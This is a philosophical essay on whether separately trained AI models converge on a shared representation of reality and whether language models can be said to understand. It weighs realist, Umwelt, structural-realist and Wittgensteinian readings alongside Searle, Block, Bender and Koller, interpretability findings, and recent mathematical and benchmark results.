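Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for a common target. They imagine a simplified world in which events happen one after another, and in which a camera or a writer can record each event. Suppose something red, orange or blue appears each time. Red and orange things often appear close together, as at sunset. In 32 pairs of neighbouring events, the counts might be:

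| First event | Then red | Then orange | Then blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Orange | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Blue | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |

Red and orange each make up a quarter of the events. If the order were random, red would come before orange in 1/4 × 1/4 of the pairs, or 2 out of 32. The actual number is 3. The *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of two events is the logarithm of the ratio between the actual and the expected frequency:

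PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

For red and orange, the PMI is log₂(3/2), or about 0.58. For red and blue, we would expect 4 pairs by chance but there is only 1, so the PMI is log₂(1/4) = −2. A PMI of zero means two events occur together exactly as often as expected by chance.

A *contrastive learner* is a network trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from observations paired at random. It turns each observation into a list of numbers and measures the similarity of two observations by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Training adjusts the lists until the similarity of a pair equals the logarithm of the odds that the pair is real. If half of the training pairs are real, those odds are 3 to 2 for red and orange and 1 to 4 for red and blue. PMI is the logarithm of these same ratios, so an ideal learner's similarities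 equal PMI. If the share of real pairs is different, all the similarities shift by the same amount.

The camera records a red event as certain pixel values, and the writer records it as the word "red". Only the labels in the table of counts differ, so learners trained on pixels and on words learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues conclude that both represent statistics of the events themselves.

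This conclusion depends on the assumption of *one-to-one observation*: different events must always produce different observations, and the same event must always produce the same one. Suppose instead that the writer uses "red" for orange things too. In the written record, "red" then follows "red" in 14 pairs and "blue" follows "red" in 2. The two learners now arrive at different similarities:

| Events | Similarity learned from pixels | Similarity learned from words |
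|---|---|---|
| Red and red | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Red and orange | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Red and blue | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Blue and blue | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Both learners separate blue from the other colours to the same degree, but only the one trained on pixels distinguishes red from orange. Real models of images and captions similarly agree on broad groups and differ on the details within them. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof holds strictly only for one-to-one observation. For example, a description can't convey everything about seeing a total solar eclipse, and a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. In such cases, Huh and colleagues suggest, models will agree only up to a limit set by the information their data have in common.

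The proof also assumes both learners get the same events in the same proportions. Suppose a photographer throws away 12 of the 14 pairs in which blue follows blue. Red and orange now each make up 40% of the remaining events, so we would expect 3.2 of the 20 remaining pairs to be red then orange by chance. The actual number is still 3, so the PMI drops from 0.58 to about −0.09. A learner trained on these photographs would agree perfectly with one trained on accurate captions for them, and both would be wrong about how red and orange are related in the world.

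The proof therefore shows that certain learners recover the co-occurrence statistics of their data. It assumes that the data preserve the co-occurrence statistics of events in the world. Huh and colleagues allow that an "event" may be only an index that links observations, with no further physical meaning. A constructive empiricist could accept the whole proof on that reading.

Huh and colleagues also tested the idea on real colours. They calculated PMI from pixel colours in small photographs, and the resulting arrangement of colours roughly matched the one that language models learn from text. Both resembled a standard chart of how similar people find different colours. This supports the claim that co-occurrence can make models of images and text agree. But cameras record colour in a way designed for human eyes, so both arrangements may reflect human colour vision rather than the structure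 of light.

### What else the models have in common

Step 2 requires that a common target explain the models' agreement better than other things they share. Huh and colleagues describe three pressures towards agreement: fewer solutions work for many tasks than for only a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and networks are biased towards simple solutions.

All three are plausible, but they would operate whatever the networks were converging on. If people choose the tasks, the remaining solutions are those that suit people's purposes. If networks are biased towards simple solutions, they may all make the same simple mistake. Huh and colleagues connect simplicity with truth by adding the assumption that the fundamental laws of nature are simple.

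Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, offer a rival explanation. They point out that for all the models in these comparisons, people took the photographs, named the object categories and chose the training tasks. Most of the models also have one of two basic designs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that researchers often try to imitate human performance and that designs which run well on the available chips have an advantage.

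The test items may also contribute to the convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* points out that an activation depends on the input as well as on the model. Two models may both place two photographs of a beach close together mainly because the photographs are nearly identical.

Among the models of matter, two of these causes, shared training data and shared design, measurably affected how alike two models were. If only the structure of the world made models agree, neither should matter so much.

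*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) provides some evidence for realism. In its experiments on models that predict how a visual scene will change, a simple mapping between the activations of separately trained models preserved their ability to plan actions, at least for several pairs of good models. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because one model could use what another had computed. But the experiments also revealed limits connected with the models' design. And if two models learn from the same environment, their agreement doesn't show whether the environment itself or the choice of data from it is responsible.

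A shared human background currently explains the convergence about as well as a shared world does. The two explanations are compatible, since people take photographs of real things. Realists would have a stronger case if they claimed that the world is one cause of the convergence and then tried to measure how much convergence remains when the other causes vary.

### Structural realism

Realists can also respond to Laudan by claiming less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the modern version of this response to John Worrall, who proposed it in 1989. Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in a solid aether, and James Clerk Maxwell replaced this with the electromagnetic field. The two theories differ on what light is, but much of the mathematical structure of Fresnel's theory survived in Maxwell's. Worrall concluded that we should believe successful theories about structure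 but not about the nature of things.

The idea also works for less mathematical theories. Phlogiston chemists thought that a burning substance releases phlogiston, while Lavoisier thought that it takes up oxygen. Both treated burning, breathing and the conversion of a metal to its powdery oxide as one kind of process, and smelting as its reverse.

Structural realists disagree about what this implies. Worrall holds that we can claim to know only the structure of unobservable things. *Ontic* structural realism is a claim about what exists, and some of its defenders hold that there is nothing but structure. Van Fraassen's empiricist version requires no belief in anything unobservable. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, adds *structural idealism*, the view that people impose structures on experience to organise and predict it. He classified three of five influential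 machine learning papers as structural idealist and none as structural realist, but one coder's reading of five papers can't show what the field believes.

Separately trained networks share relations, as a structural realist would hope, but these relations are weak. Gröger et al. and You et al. both found that models of images and text agree much more on which items are near each other than on how near they are. A list of neighbours contains far less structure than the equations in Worrall's example, which make precise predictions about light.

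Newman's objection, that a shared structure is easy to find if we may choose the relations freely, applies here. The realist's best reply is that researchers don't choose the relation freely, because they decide to compare distances between activations before they see the results. This answers the objection for the similarity between two models. To show that the world shares this structure, a researcher would also have to say which relation in the world it corresponds to. Researchers can do that for cities on a map, but nobody has done it for "everything that produces images and text". *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* notes that there is still no consensus on what "Platonic object" the models are supposed to be approaching.

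### The world as an organism finds it

Bosch and colleagues take the word *Umwelt* from biology, where it means the world as an organism perceives it, which depends on what matters to that organism. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't, but they don't see red. According to the Umwelt hypothesis, a system's representations depend on its senses, goals, resources and surroundings, and two systems' representations agree where these factors overlap. A network trained to recognise dog breeds and one trained to detect tumours pick out different features, and neither is a better model of the world.

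Bosch and colleagues connect this view with pragmatism. A hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is and what actions it can take, and a simulation of every particle would not help it. They expect systems to have many equally good representations for different purposes, whereas a realist like Huh expects one.

Realists have a good reply, because this explanation also depends on what the world is like. Bosch and colleagues say that language and vision models become similar because both have to represent the same coarse causal structure to perform well. A realist could agree and add that the bat and the bee each represent a different part of reality correctly. Bosch and colleagues also allow that some representations may be universal. For example, an animal can benefit from detecting solid objects in its way whether it uses sight, touch or echoes. This view is therefore compatible with a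 world that has its own structure. It conflicts with the claim that there is a single best way to represent that structure, but a realist could give up that claim.

### Converging on human practice

*Reality and Practice*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, accepts the mathematics and the finding that models converge, but rejects the Platonic conclusion. It argues that the mathematics is purely relational. Researchers compare models by the similarities among each model's representations, and the proof's result is a statistic of the data. Neither the comparison nor the proof requires an ideal reality behind the data.

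*Reality and Practice* proposes a different interpretation, based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Wittgenstein pointed out that chess, football and patience share no single feature that makes them all games. They are connected by overlapping similarities, like the members of a family. The paper argues that the categories models learn are useful groupings of this kind. Images and text match because people photograph, name and talk about things during shared activities, subject to physical constraints. Since those activities change, the arrangement that models converge on reflects human practice at a particular time.

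This seems right about many categories. What people count as a weed, a toy or a luxury depends on what they do with things, and a model that groups weeds together has learned something about gardening. The realist's best reply is that people don't decide the physical constraints, such as whether salt dissolves in water. It would be hard to explain by human practice alone why models that read molecules as strings agree with models that use the positions of atoms, although people did invent the string notation.

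Researchers could also test the snapshot idea by training one group of models on texts from around 1900 and another on recent texts. If the models have learned human practice, the two groups should arrange items differently wherever practice has changed. A realist would expect only small differences for things like the boiling points of common liquids, where people's activities have changed but the facts haven't. If the differences were equally large there, that would count against realism.

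### Agreement and content

Landau and Keren make the more general criticism that alignment measures compare patterns of similarity, which don't determine what a state is about. They argue that since Fodor's disjunction problem arises for one model, it arises just as much for two models that agree. They distinguish a modest reading of Huh and colleagues, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations, from a stronger one, that models recover the structure of reality. They think the evidence is compatible with an even weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

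In their view, to support the stronger reading, researchers would need to identify the states that carry content, explain how those states contribute to success and failure at particular tasks, and show how later parts of the network use them. Theories like Shea's require this evidence, and similarity scores don't provide any of it.

A realist can reply that something can be evidence without having content. Old trees in a valley have the same sequence of wide and narrow rings because they lived through the same weather. Researchers can learn about past droughts from this agreement without deciding whether tree rings represent anything. Likewise, agreement between networks might be evidence about the world whether or not their activations represent it. This reply seems sound, but it gives up part of the original hypothesis. Huh and colleagues claim that models have increasingly accurate representations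 of reality, and a representation must have content to be accurate.

Landau and Keren also cite the correction for chance similarity as support, suggesting that it makes the disjunction problem a practical concern. But chance similarity and the disjunction problem are separate issues. Shuffling the captions can show that two models are no more alike than chance would make them, but it can't show what either model represents. Even perfect agreement that passed every such test would leave the disjunction problem unsolved.

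### Noise or systematic difference

The realist and Umwelt readings make different predictions about how models differ. Huh and colleagues report that strong vision models are alike, while weak ones differ in various ways. If so, the remaining differences should be a kind of noise that shrinks as models improve. Bosch and colleagues expect many of the differences to be systematic, and to remain as long as the systems have different senses, goals or designs.

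They cite a good deal of evidence for systematic differences. Most conventionally trained vision networks rely on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on overall shape. Better performance doesn't always make a network more similar to the brain. Vision models also share one arrangement of the items within a class, while language models share a different one.

None of this is decisive against realism. Huh and colleagues say that models with different information can't fully converge, and that systems built for a single purpose may not converge at all, so differences between how a bee and a person represent the world aren't a counterexample to their claim. Some of the evidence is also ambiguous. Bosch and colleagues count differences between networks that started from different random weights as systematic, but those differences don't reflect adaptation to different ways of life.

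A better test would give networks the same information and vary everything else. Researchers could build a simulated world in which robots move among objects, so that they know its complete state at every moment. They would then train networks that differ in the following ways:

- Some receive camera images and others receive sonar, designed so that both contain the same information.
- Some are transformers and others have a very different design.
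- Each learns a dozen tasks, but different groups learn different dozens. (Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems trained on many tasks.)
- Some learn from randomly chosen scenes and others only from scenes that contain food.

They would need several sizes of network and several random starts for each combination. Networks that differ only in their random start show how much disagreement noise alone produces. The researchers would compare how all the networks arrange the same states of the world, using the same number of neighbours, the same choice of layers and the same correction for chance throughout. The results might look like this:

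| Networks compared | Small networks | Large networks, if the differences are noise | Large networks, if they are systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random start only | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Different tasks | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Different sensors | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

If the gap between the rows closed as the networks grew, that would count heavily against the Umwelt hypothesis, at least for systems with the same information. If the gap persisted, and researchers could use shared tasks and sensors to predict which new networks would agree, the claim that all capable systems approach one representation would be false for this world. Bosch and colleagues doubt that scale would remove such differences, although they think arguments about the limit of scale don't help explain existing species. Both sides should agree on the network sizes beforehand, because a realist who responded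 to every remaining gap by asking for larger networks would no longer be making a testable claim.

The networks trained on scenes with food would test step 3. Because the researchers know the true statistics of the simulated world, they can check whether these networks agree more with each other than with the world, as the learners in the photographer example did. Repeating the experiment in many simulated worlds would also give an estimate of how often agreement goes with truth, which the historical argument for realism lacks.

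The estimate would apply only to worlds like the simulated ones, which a programmer has built from a limited number of variables. Nature may not have a structure as easy to recover. Bosch and colleagues suggest a complementary approach that uses real data to study models of smell or echolocation and models based on other species. If those models agreed with the usual ones wherever they had the same information, a human-centred background would no longer be a good explanation for convergence.

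### What the experiment could not separate

Suppose the gap closes in every simulated world, and the networks' shared arrangement matches the true one. A pragmatist who gives up the prediction about systematic differences can still say the arrangement is good because it is useful for every task, and that matching the world doesn't make it any better. A realist will say the arrangement is useful because it matches the world. Both would expect the same scores from any further network.

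Such experiments also can't decide between the versions of structural realism. Networks will recover the same structure whether only structure exists or things also have natures that nobody can know. Van Fraassen could accept the results as measurements that fit together, as he accepted Perrin's values for N, and still decline to believe in anything unobservable behind the data. The programmer can look up what lies behind the data in the simulated world, but nobody can do that for nature.

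## Judging whether a model understands

Several well-known arguments hold that a network could recover the true structure of its world and still understand nothing about it. Evidence affects these arguments to very different degrees. No discovery about what a program does or how it works would refute John Searle's argument. Ned Block's argument rules out judging understanding by behaviour alone but allows evidence about how the system works internally. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument depends on what the system has learned from. Other critics predicted that language models would fail at particular tasks, and some of those predictions were wrong.

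### A room, a table and an octopus

In 1980 Searle imagined himself alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside push questions under the door in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the characters in the rulebook, copies out the ones listed beside them and pushes those back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running a program also handles symbols by their shape alone, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

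Many critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he contained the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The critics can say that his head would then hold a second system, whose understanding he wouldn't notice. No experiment helps either side. If a probe found a map inside the program, Searle would regard the map as more symbols. His bridge principle is that handling symbols by their shape never amounts to understanding what they mean, and its only support is people's intuition about the man in the room.

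In 1981, Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and returns the next line. It would talk as well as a person, but the intelligence in its replies would belong to the people who compiled the conversations. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour.

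Nobody could build Block's lookup table. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those strings are nonsense, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to store. Millière and Buckner point out that language models memorise some passages word for word, but also write text that appears nowhere in their training data and have limited storage. So language models aren't lookup tables in Block's sense. They could still be nearly as shallow, such as a large collection of rules of thumb, and researchers have to look inside them to find out.

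Bender and Koller's 2020 argument is about learning. They imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. She doesn't notice the switch during small talk. Then she writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus couldn't help, because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

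This has not held up as a prediction about language models, which have processed a great deal of text about bears and sticks and can give usable advice. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that the octopus had seen only small talk, but then it would fail because it had seen too little text, not because it had learned from text alone.

Their claim about meaning doesn't depend on the bear example. They take meaning to be a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate. Their bridge principle is that nobody can learn this relation from the words alone. Millière and Buckner connect this with the older problem that someone who looks up unknown words in a dictionary finds only more words. They also report a reply by Piantadosi and Hill, who point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meanings although nobody can point to either as they could to a bear. Such words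 get their meaning largely from their connections with other words, and text contains many of these connections. This is a good reply for some words, but it doesn't seem to work for "bear".

### What critics said models couldn't do

Descartes could not conceive of a machine that would answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it. Chatbots now do this well enough to pass short Turing tests. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that a statistical model would score "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order as equally unlike English, even though only the first is grammatical.

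Researchers test whether a model has learned subject-verb agreement by giving it the beginning of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would prefer "is". Modern models generally prefer "are", and some do so after training only on text in which subjects and verbs are next to each other. So a learner can pick up a good deal of grammar from text. These results don't settle Chomsky's better-known argument, that children must have some innate knowledge of grammar because they hear so little language, since language models train on vastly more words than any child hears.

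More recent sceptics hold that models succeed only on problems close to those in their training data. Mathematics has provided the hardest test of this view. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

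The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the next day that both the statement and the proof are correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that the proof relies on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

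In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who says critics can no longer object that AI solves only the famous problems that happen to suit it. Yudkowsky's reason is that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch for.

The proof refutes the claim that systems like Claude can only repeat their training data with small changes, because no text contained a proof. Even if Claude only combined known techniques, mathematicians do that too, and none had found this combination since 1859. The proof is less decisive against Browning and LeCun's prediction about systems trained on language alone, because Claude has also learned from images. It doesn't affect Searle's argument, because the programs that checked the proof also followed every step correctly, and nobody thinks they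 understand prime numbers.

### Easy questions, sixteen times

Four days after Alpöge's announcement, researchers at Google published evidence that supports the opposite conclusion. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, they answered all four variants correctly on all four tries in only 86% of the families.

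Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. When one of the twelve best models made a mistake in a family, it usually failed on only one variant and answered the other three correctly on every try.

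Interpreting this requires a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what a system does on a given occasion. Performance can overstate or understate competence, as when a student does well because they have already seen the exam paper or badly because they have a fever. Millière and Buckner describe a case in which language models' failure was misleading. The models failed almost completely on tests that required them to handle new sentence structures, but their scores improved significantly after researchers removed an accidental link in the training data between a structure and its position in the sentence.

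Kelly and colleagues argue that a model lacking the ability to answer a kind of question should tend to fail all four variants. Models usually don't fail all four, so many of the failures look like lapses in performance. About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, which is weak evidence about reasoning. But in 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Sceptics would expect this error from a system that relies on remembered patterns.

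People make such mistakes too. When Kelly's team asked four people about an event that never happened, three of them named a real treaty. Overall, people answered 90.8% of the questions correctly on a single try, although the researchers had kept only families of questions in which at least three of the four raters got the original right. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and were good at counting objects, which the models did poorly on.

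The exam refutes the assumption that a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis must be reliable at everything easier. If understanding required consistent success, the exam would also refute the claim that models understand, but most people would fail that requirement too. The rates don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers included only questions that some model had already got wrong.

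### The redescription fallacy

The redescription fallacy is the argument that no test result matters because a language model "only predicts the next word". Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in it. It leaves out the later stages of training, in which developers adjust models to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. It also treats the goal of training as a full description of what the trained system does. Eyes, for example, can see, even though natural selection preserved them because they helped animals leave offspring.

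The argument assumes that a system can do only what its training directly rewarded. The Othello network is evidence against this, because it learned to keep track of the discs even though its training rewarded it only for predicting moves. Anyone arguing that a model understands still has to identify something inside it and explain why that amounts to understanding.

### Three kinds of understanding

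*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, makes such a case. They assume that understanding something means grasping the connections within it, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by what each connects.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. As evidence, Beckmann and Queloz cite a direction in the activations of the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input names it, describes it, mentions it in another language or shows a picture of it. The direction reaches its highest values only for that bridge, so it stands for something more specific than bridges or landmarks. When researchers held the direction at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about the model's own physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

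*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts. In a simplified example, the weights of one layer turn the direction for the bridge into

0.9 × "San Francisco" + 1.0 × "completed in 1937" + 0.8 × "designed by Joseph Strauss",

which makes these facts available to later layers whenever the bridge comes up. Some networks also track facts that change, as the Othello network does with its discs.

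*Principled understanding* connects many facts under one rule. In the main example, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12, so 55 + 71 gives 13 rather than 126. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

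Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations. If 113 steps make a full circle, turning by 55 steps and then by 71 leaves you 13 steps from the start, so the wrapping around takes care of itself. The network then gives each possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle that remains after turning back by that many steps. The right answer leaves no angle and scores 1, but on a single circle its neighbours score almost as much. So the network repeats the calculation on circles where each step is a larger turn, and adds up the scores. With a second circle on which each step is, say, forty times as large, the scores are:

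| Possible answer | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.91 |

The second circle rules out 14 but leaves 16 close behind. The network used five circles, which together give a clear winner.

To see how this method developed, the researchers disabled either the rotation circuit or everything else at different points in training. The circuit took shape while the network was still relying on memorised sums. Accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect only after a penalty on large weights had removed the memorised answers. For a while, then, the network was more competent than its test scores indicated.

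### A clock and a committee

The measurements on this network are good evidence that it stopped memorising and started calculating. Whether it understands addition depends on whether grasping connections is enough for understanding, and whether having a compact circuit counts as grasping them. Beckmann and Queloz support the first claim by pointing to wide agreement among philosophers who study understanding.

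An ordinary clock is an awkward case for Beckmann and Queloz. Its hour hand adds hours by rotating and wraps around at 12, so it works on the same principle as the network, but nobody thinks a clock understands arithmetic. They could reply that the network found the principle by compressing thousands of examples, while a clockmaker built it into the clock. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes understanding depend on how the circuit arose as well as on what it does. They could also say that a clock lacks the concepts and facts that the other kinds of understanding involve, but the small network has learned only sums, so by that standard it is a poor example of understanding too.

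Beckmann and Queloz raise a different difficulty, which is that a large language model rarely relies on a single mechanism. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is around 92 and another works out that it ends in 5. Together they produce 95. Beckmann and Queloz compare such a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

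A model that has a good mechanism for a task doesn't always rely on it. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it. Models are less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about apples, edible fruits and fruits. Beckmann and Queloz think that people also rely on shortcuts, but are better at overriding them in favour of a simpler explanation. Finding a good circuit therefore shows what a model is capable of, but doesn't show that the model relied on that circuit to answer a given question.

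### Beyond world models

In *Beyond World Models*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) object to a common inference in these debates, that a network understands because it has been found to have a world model. They don't deny that AI can understand. They define a world model as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change, and they offer three cases in which they think such a model is not enough for understanding.

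The writer Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To find out whether 641 is prime, someone sets up 641 dominoes in a row and tips the first. One stretch of the network will fall only if the number has a divisor other than 1 and itself, so for 641 it stays up. A perfect model of the dominoes could explain this by the fact that no neighbouring domino fell, and explain that by other dominoes farther back. It would never give the useful explanation, that 641 is prime.

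Mathematical proof is another case. Henri Poincaré observed that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in the order they do, as well as whether each one is correct. Gupta and Pruthi give the example of Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares (13, for example, is 4 + 9). Many mathematicians can verify it easily but struggle to understand it. Someone who understands a proof can also pick out its key step, explain why that step was natural to try, and summarise the strategy.

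The remaining case is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. A person can picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. Karl Popper held that such a person doesn't understand the theory as a solution to a problem.

One reply is that a world model could include richer states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if any abstraction can count as a state, no failure of understanding could refute the claim that understanding is having a world model. This is a fair objection to a definition that people can stretch after the fact, but it is less convincing when the claim is about a particular network, because researchers can say in advance which state they expect to find. They could look for a state that tracks whether a number is prime, change it, and see whether the network's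 predictions about the dominoes change to match. If no such state existed, the claim about that network would be false.

Gupta and Pruthi also disagree with Beckmann and Queloz less than one might expect. Beckmann and Queloz treat tracking the state of the world as only one kind of understanding, and they intend the principled kind to capture what the list of fallen dominoes lacks. Gupta and Pruthi's bridge principle is that understanding requires knowing why something holds, or what problem an idea solves. They support it with cases, and it fits how mathematicians and historians use the word "understanding".

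The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has made Poincaré's distinction a practical problem. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no explanation in ordinary language. He first blamed the paper's length, which he put at more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this figure was a joke. The paper is about 60,000 pages long. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, argues that a real proof must give people insight. This claim is about what mathematicians should want, and it leaves open whether Claude understands the proof.

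The checking programs certainly lack what Poincaré wanted, but Claude helped find the proof, and looking for a proof requires judging which steps are worth trying. This is some evidence that Claude grasps the proof's strategy, though a long search with a checker to reject mistakes could replace some of that judgment. Mathematicians could test Claude's grasp by asking it for the key steps and the reasons behind them, then seeing whether those reasons help them shorten the proof or prove something new.

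### Meaning and intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, return to the view that meaning depends on what speakers intend. Suppose that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Most people would say that her statement is false, which suggests that her intention fixed which kind of bat she was talking about. They extend this to all words, since any string of sounds could mean anything under some convention, and a speaker has to have a particular convention in mind. They argue that language models have no such intentions, so the models' outputs mean nothing, and that readers supply a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words.

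Some philosophers reply that a word can keep its meaning when one speaker picks it up from another. In one example, Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model could also refer to Peano by picking up the name from people who use it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that whoever picks up a name must still intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor when he uses it for the pet. Philosophers disagree about whether borrowing a name always requires such an intention, and experiments on models can't settle that disagreement.

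Experiments bear on whether models have anything like the intentions in question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow the intention to be implicit, which requires only that the speaker has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat and that one of them explains her words. They argue that a model can't meet even this standard, because it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers in every sentence. But that is true only of the numbers that enter the first layer. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, later layers add information from the surrounding words, so that "bank" near "mud" and "fish" comes to be about a river. Researchers could check whether the activations for the two kinds of bat differ, and whether swapping them makes a model write about cricket instead of caves.

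Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that since models learn to predict tokens from start to finish, any beliefs they have must be about tokens. This looks like the redescription fallacy.

They have a better argument in reserve. Imagine a community that writes exactly the same texts as English speakers but means something quite different by them. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues similarly that two communities in very different worlds could produce the same word statistics, so a model that learned only the statistics couldn't know which world the words are about. (He also assumes that models form no concepts, which the bridge direction gives some reason to doubt.)

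A model's words might be about the world its training texts came from, even if they would fit a different world equally well. Similarly, a photograph of one identical twin may look exactly like a photograph of the other, but it is still a picture of the twin who stood in front of the camera. Whether the causes of a representation can determine what it is about depends on which theory of content is right.

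Even if a model's outputs are meaningless, that alone does not show that the model understands nothing. A person who talks in her sleep may intend nothing by her words, but she still understands English.

### Evidence for a bridge principle

Observations could support some of these principles indirectly. For Beckmann and Queloz, the difference between a principled circuit and a collection of shortcuts matters partly because principled answers should be more trustworthy. Researchers could test this with families of questions like those in *Humanity's First Exam*. They would estimate how much each answer depends on a general circuit and how much on shortcuts, using a model whose activations they can read, then check which answers stay correct when the wording changes. If reliance on general circuits predicted success on new variants better than earlier scores did, researchers would have good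 reason to adopt Beckmann and Queloz's distinction. If it predicted nothing, the three kinds of understanding would be less useful than they seem.

The same results would support Gupta and Pruthi's view if models that could explain why a proof works also extended it more successfully than models that could only check it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's principle depends more on judgements about cases like Sita's, which researchers could collect from many speakers of many languages. Searle's principle does not predict how well a program will answer, so a program that passed every one of these tests would not be evidence against the position he took in 1980.

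## When several interpretations may stand

Searle and his critics could agree about every circuit in a language model and still disagree about whether it understands anything. When a disagreement survives the data like this, it is tempting to call it a matter of taste. But disagreements survive for different reasons, and four questions help to find the reason:

1. Would a feasible experiment separate the sides?
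2. Are they using one word in two senses?
3. Are they trying to explain different things?
4. Do they differ over what evidence could ever justify?

We should first ask whether an experiment could decide between the interpretations, because an untested disagreement is easily mistaken for a philosophical one. For example, one person may read convergence among networks as the discovery of reality, while another attributes it to shared human data. An experiment with networks in simulated worlds could show that one of them is wrong about the ways large networks differ, even though their disagreement may sound metaphysical. Until someone runs it, both readings are reasonable only as untested predictions.

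### Banning the word

In 1907 William James described an argument about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk, and as the man walks round the tree, the squirrel moves too, keeping the trunk between them. James answered that the man does go round the squirrel if "go round" means being north of it, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left.

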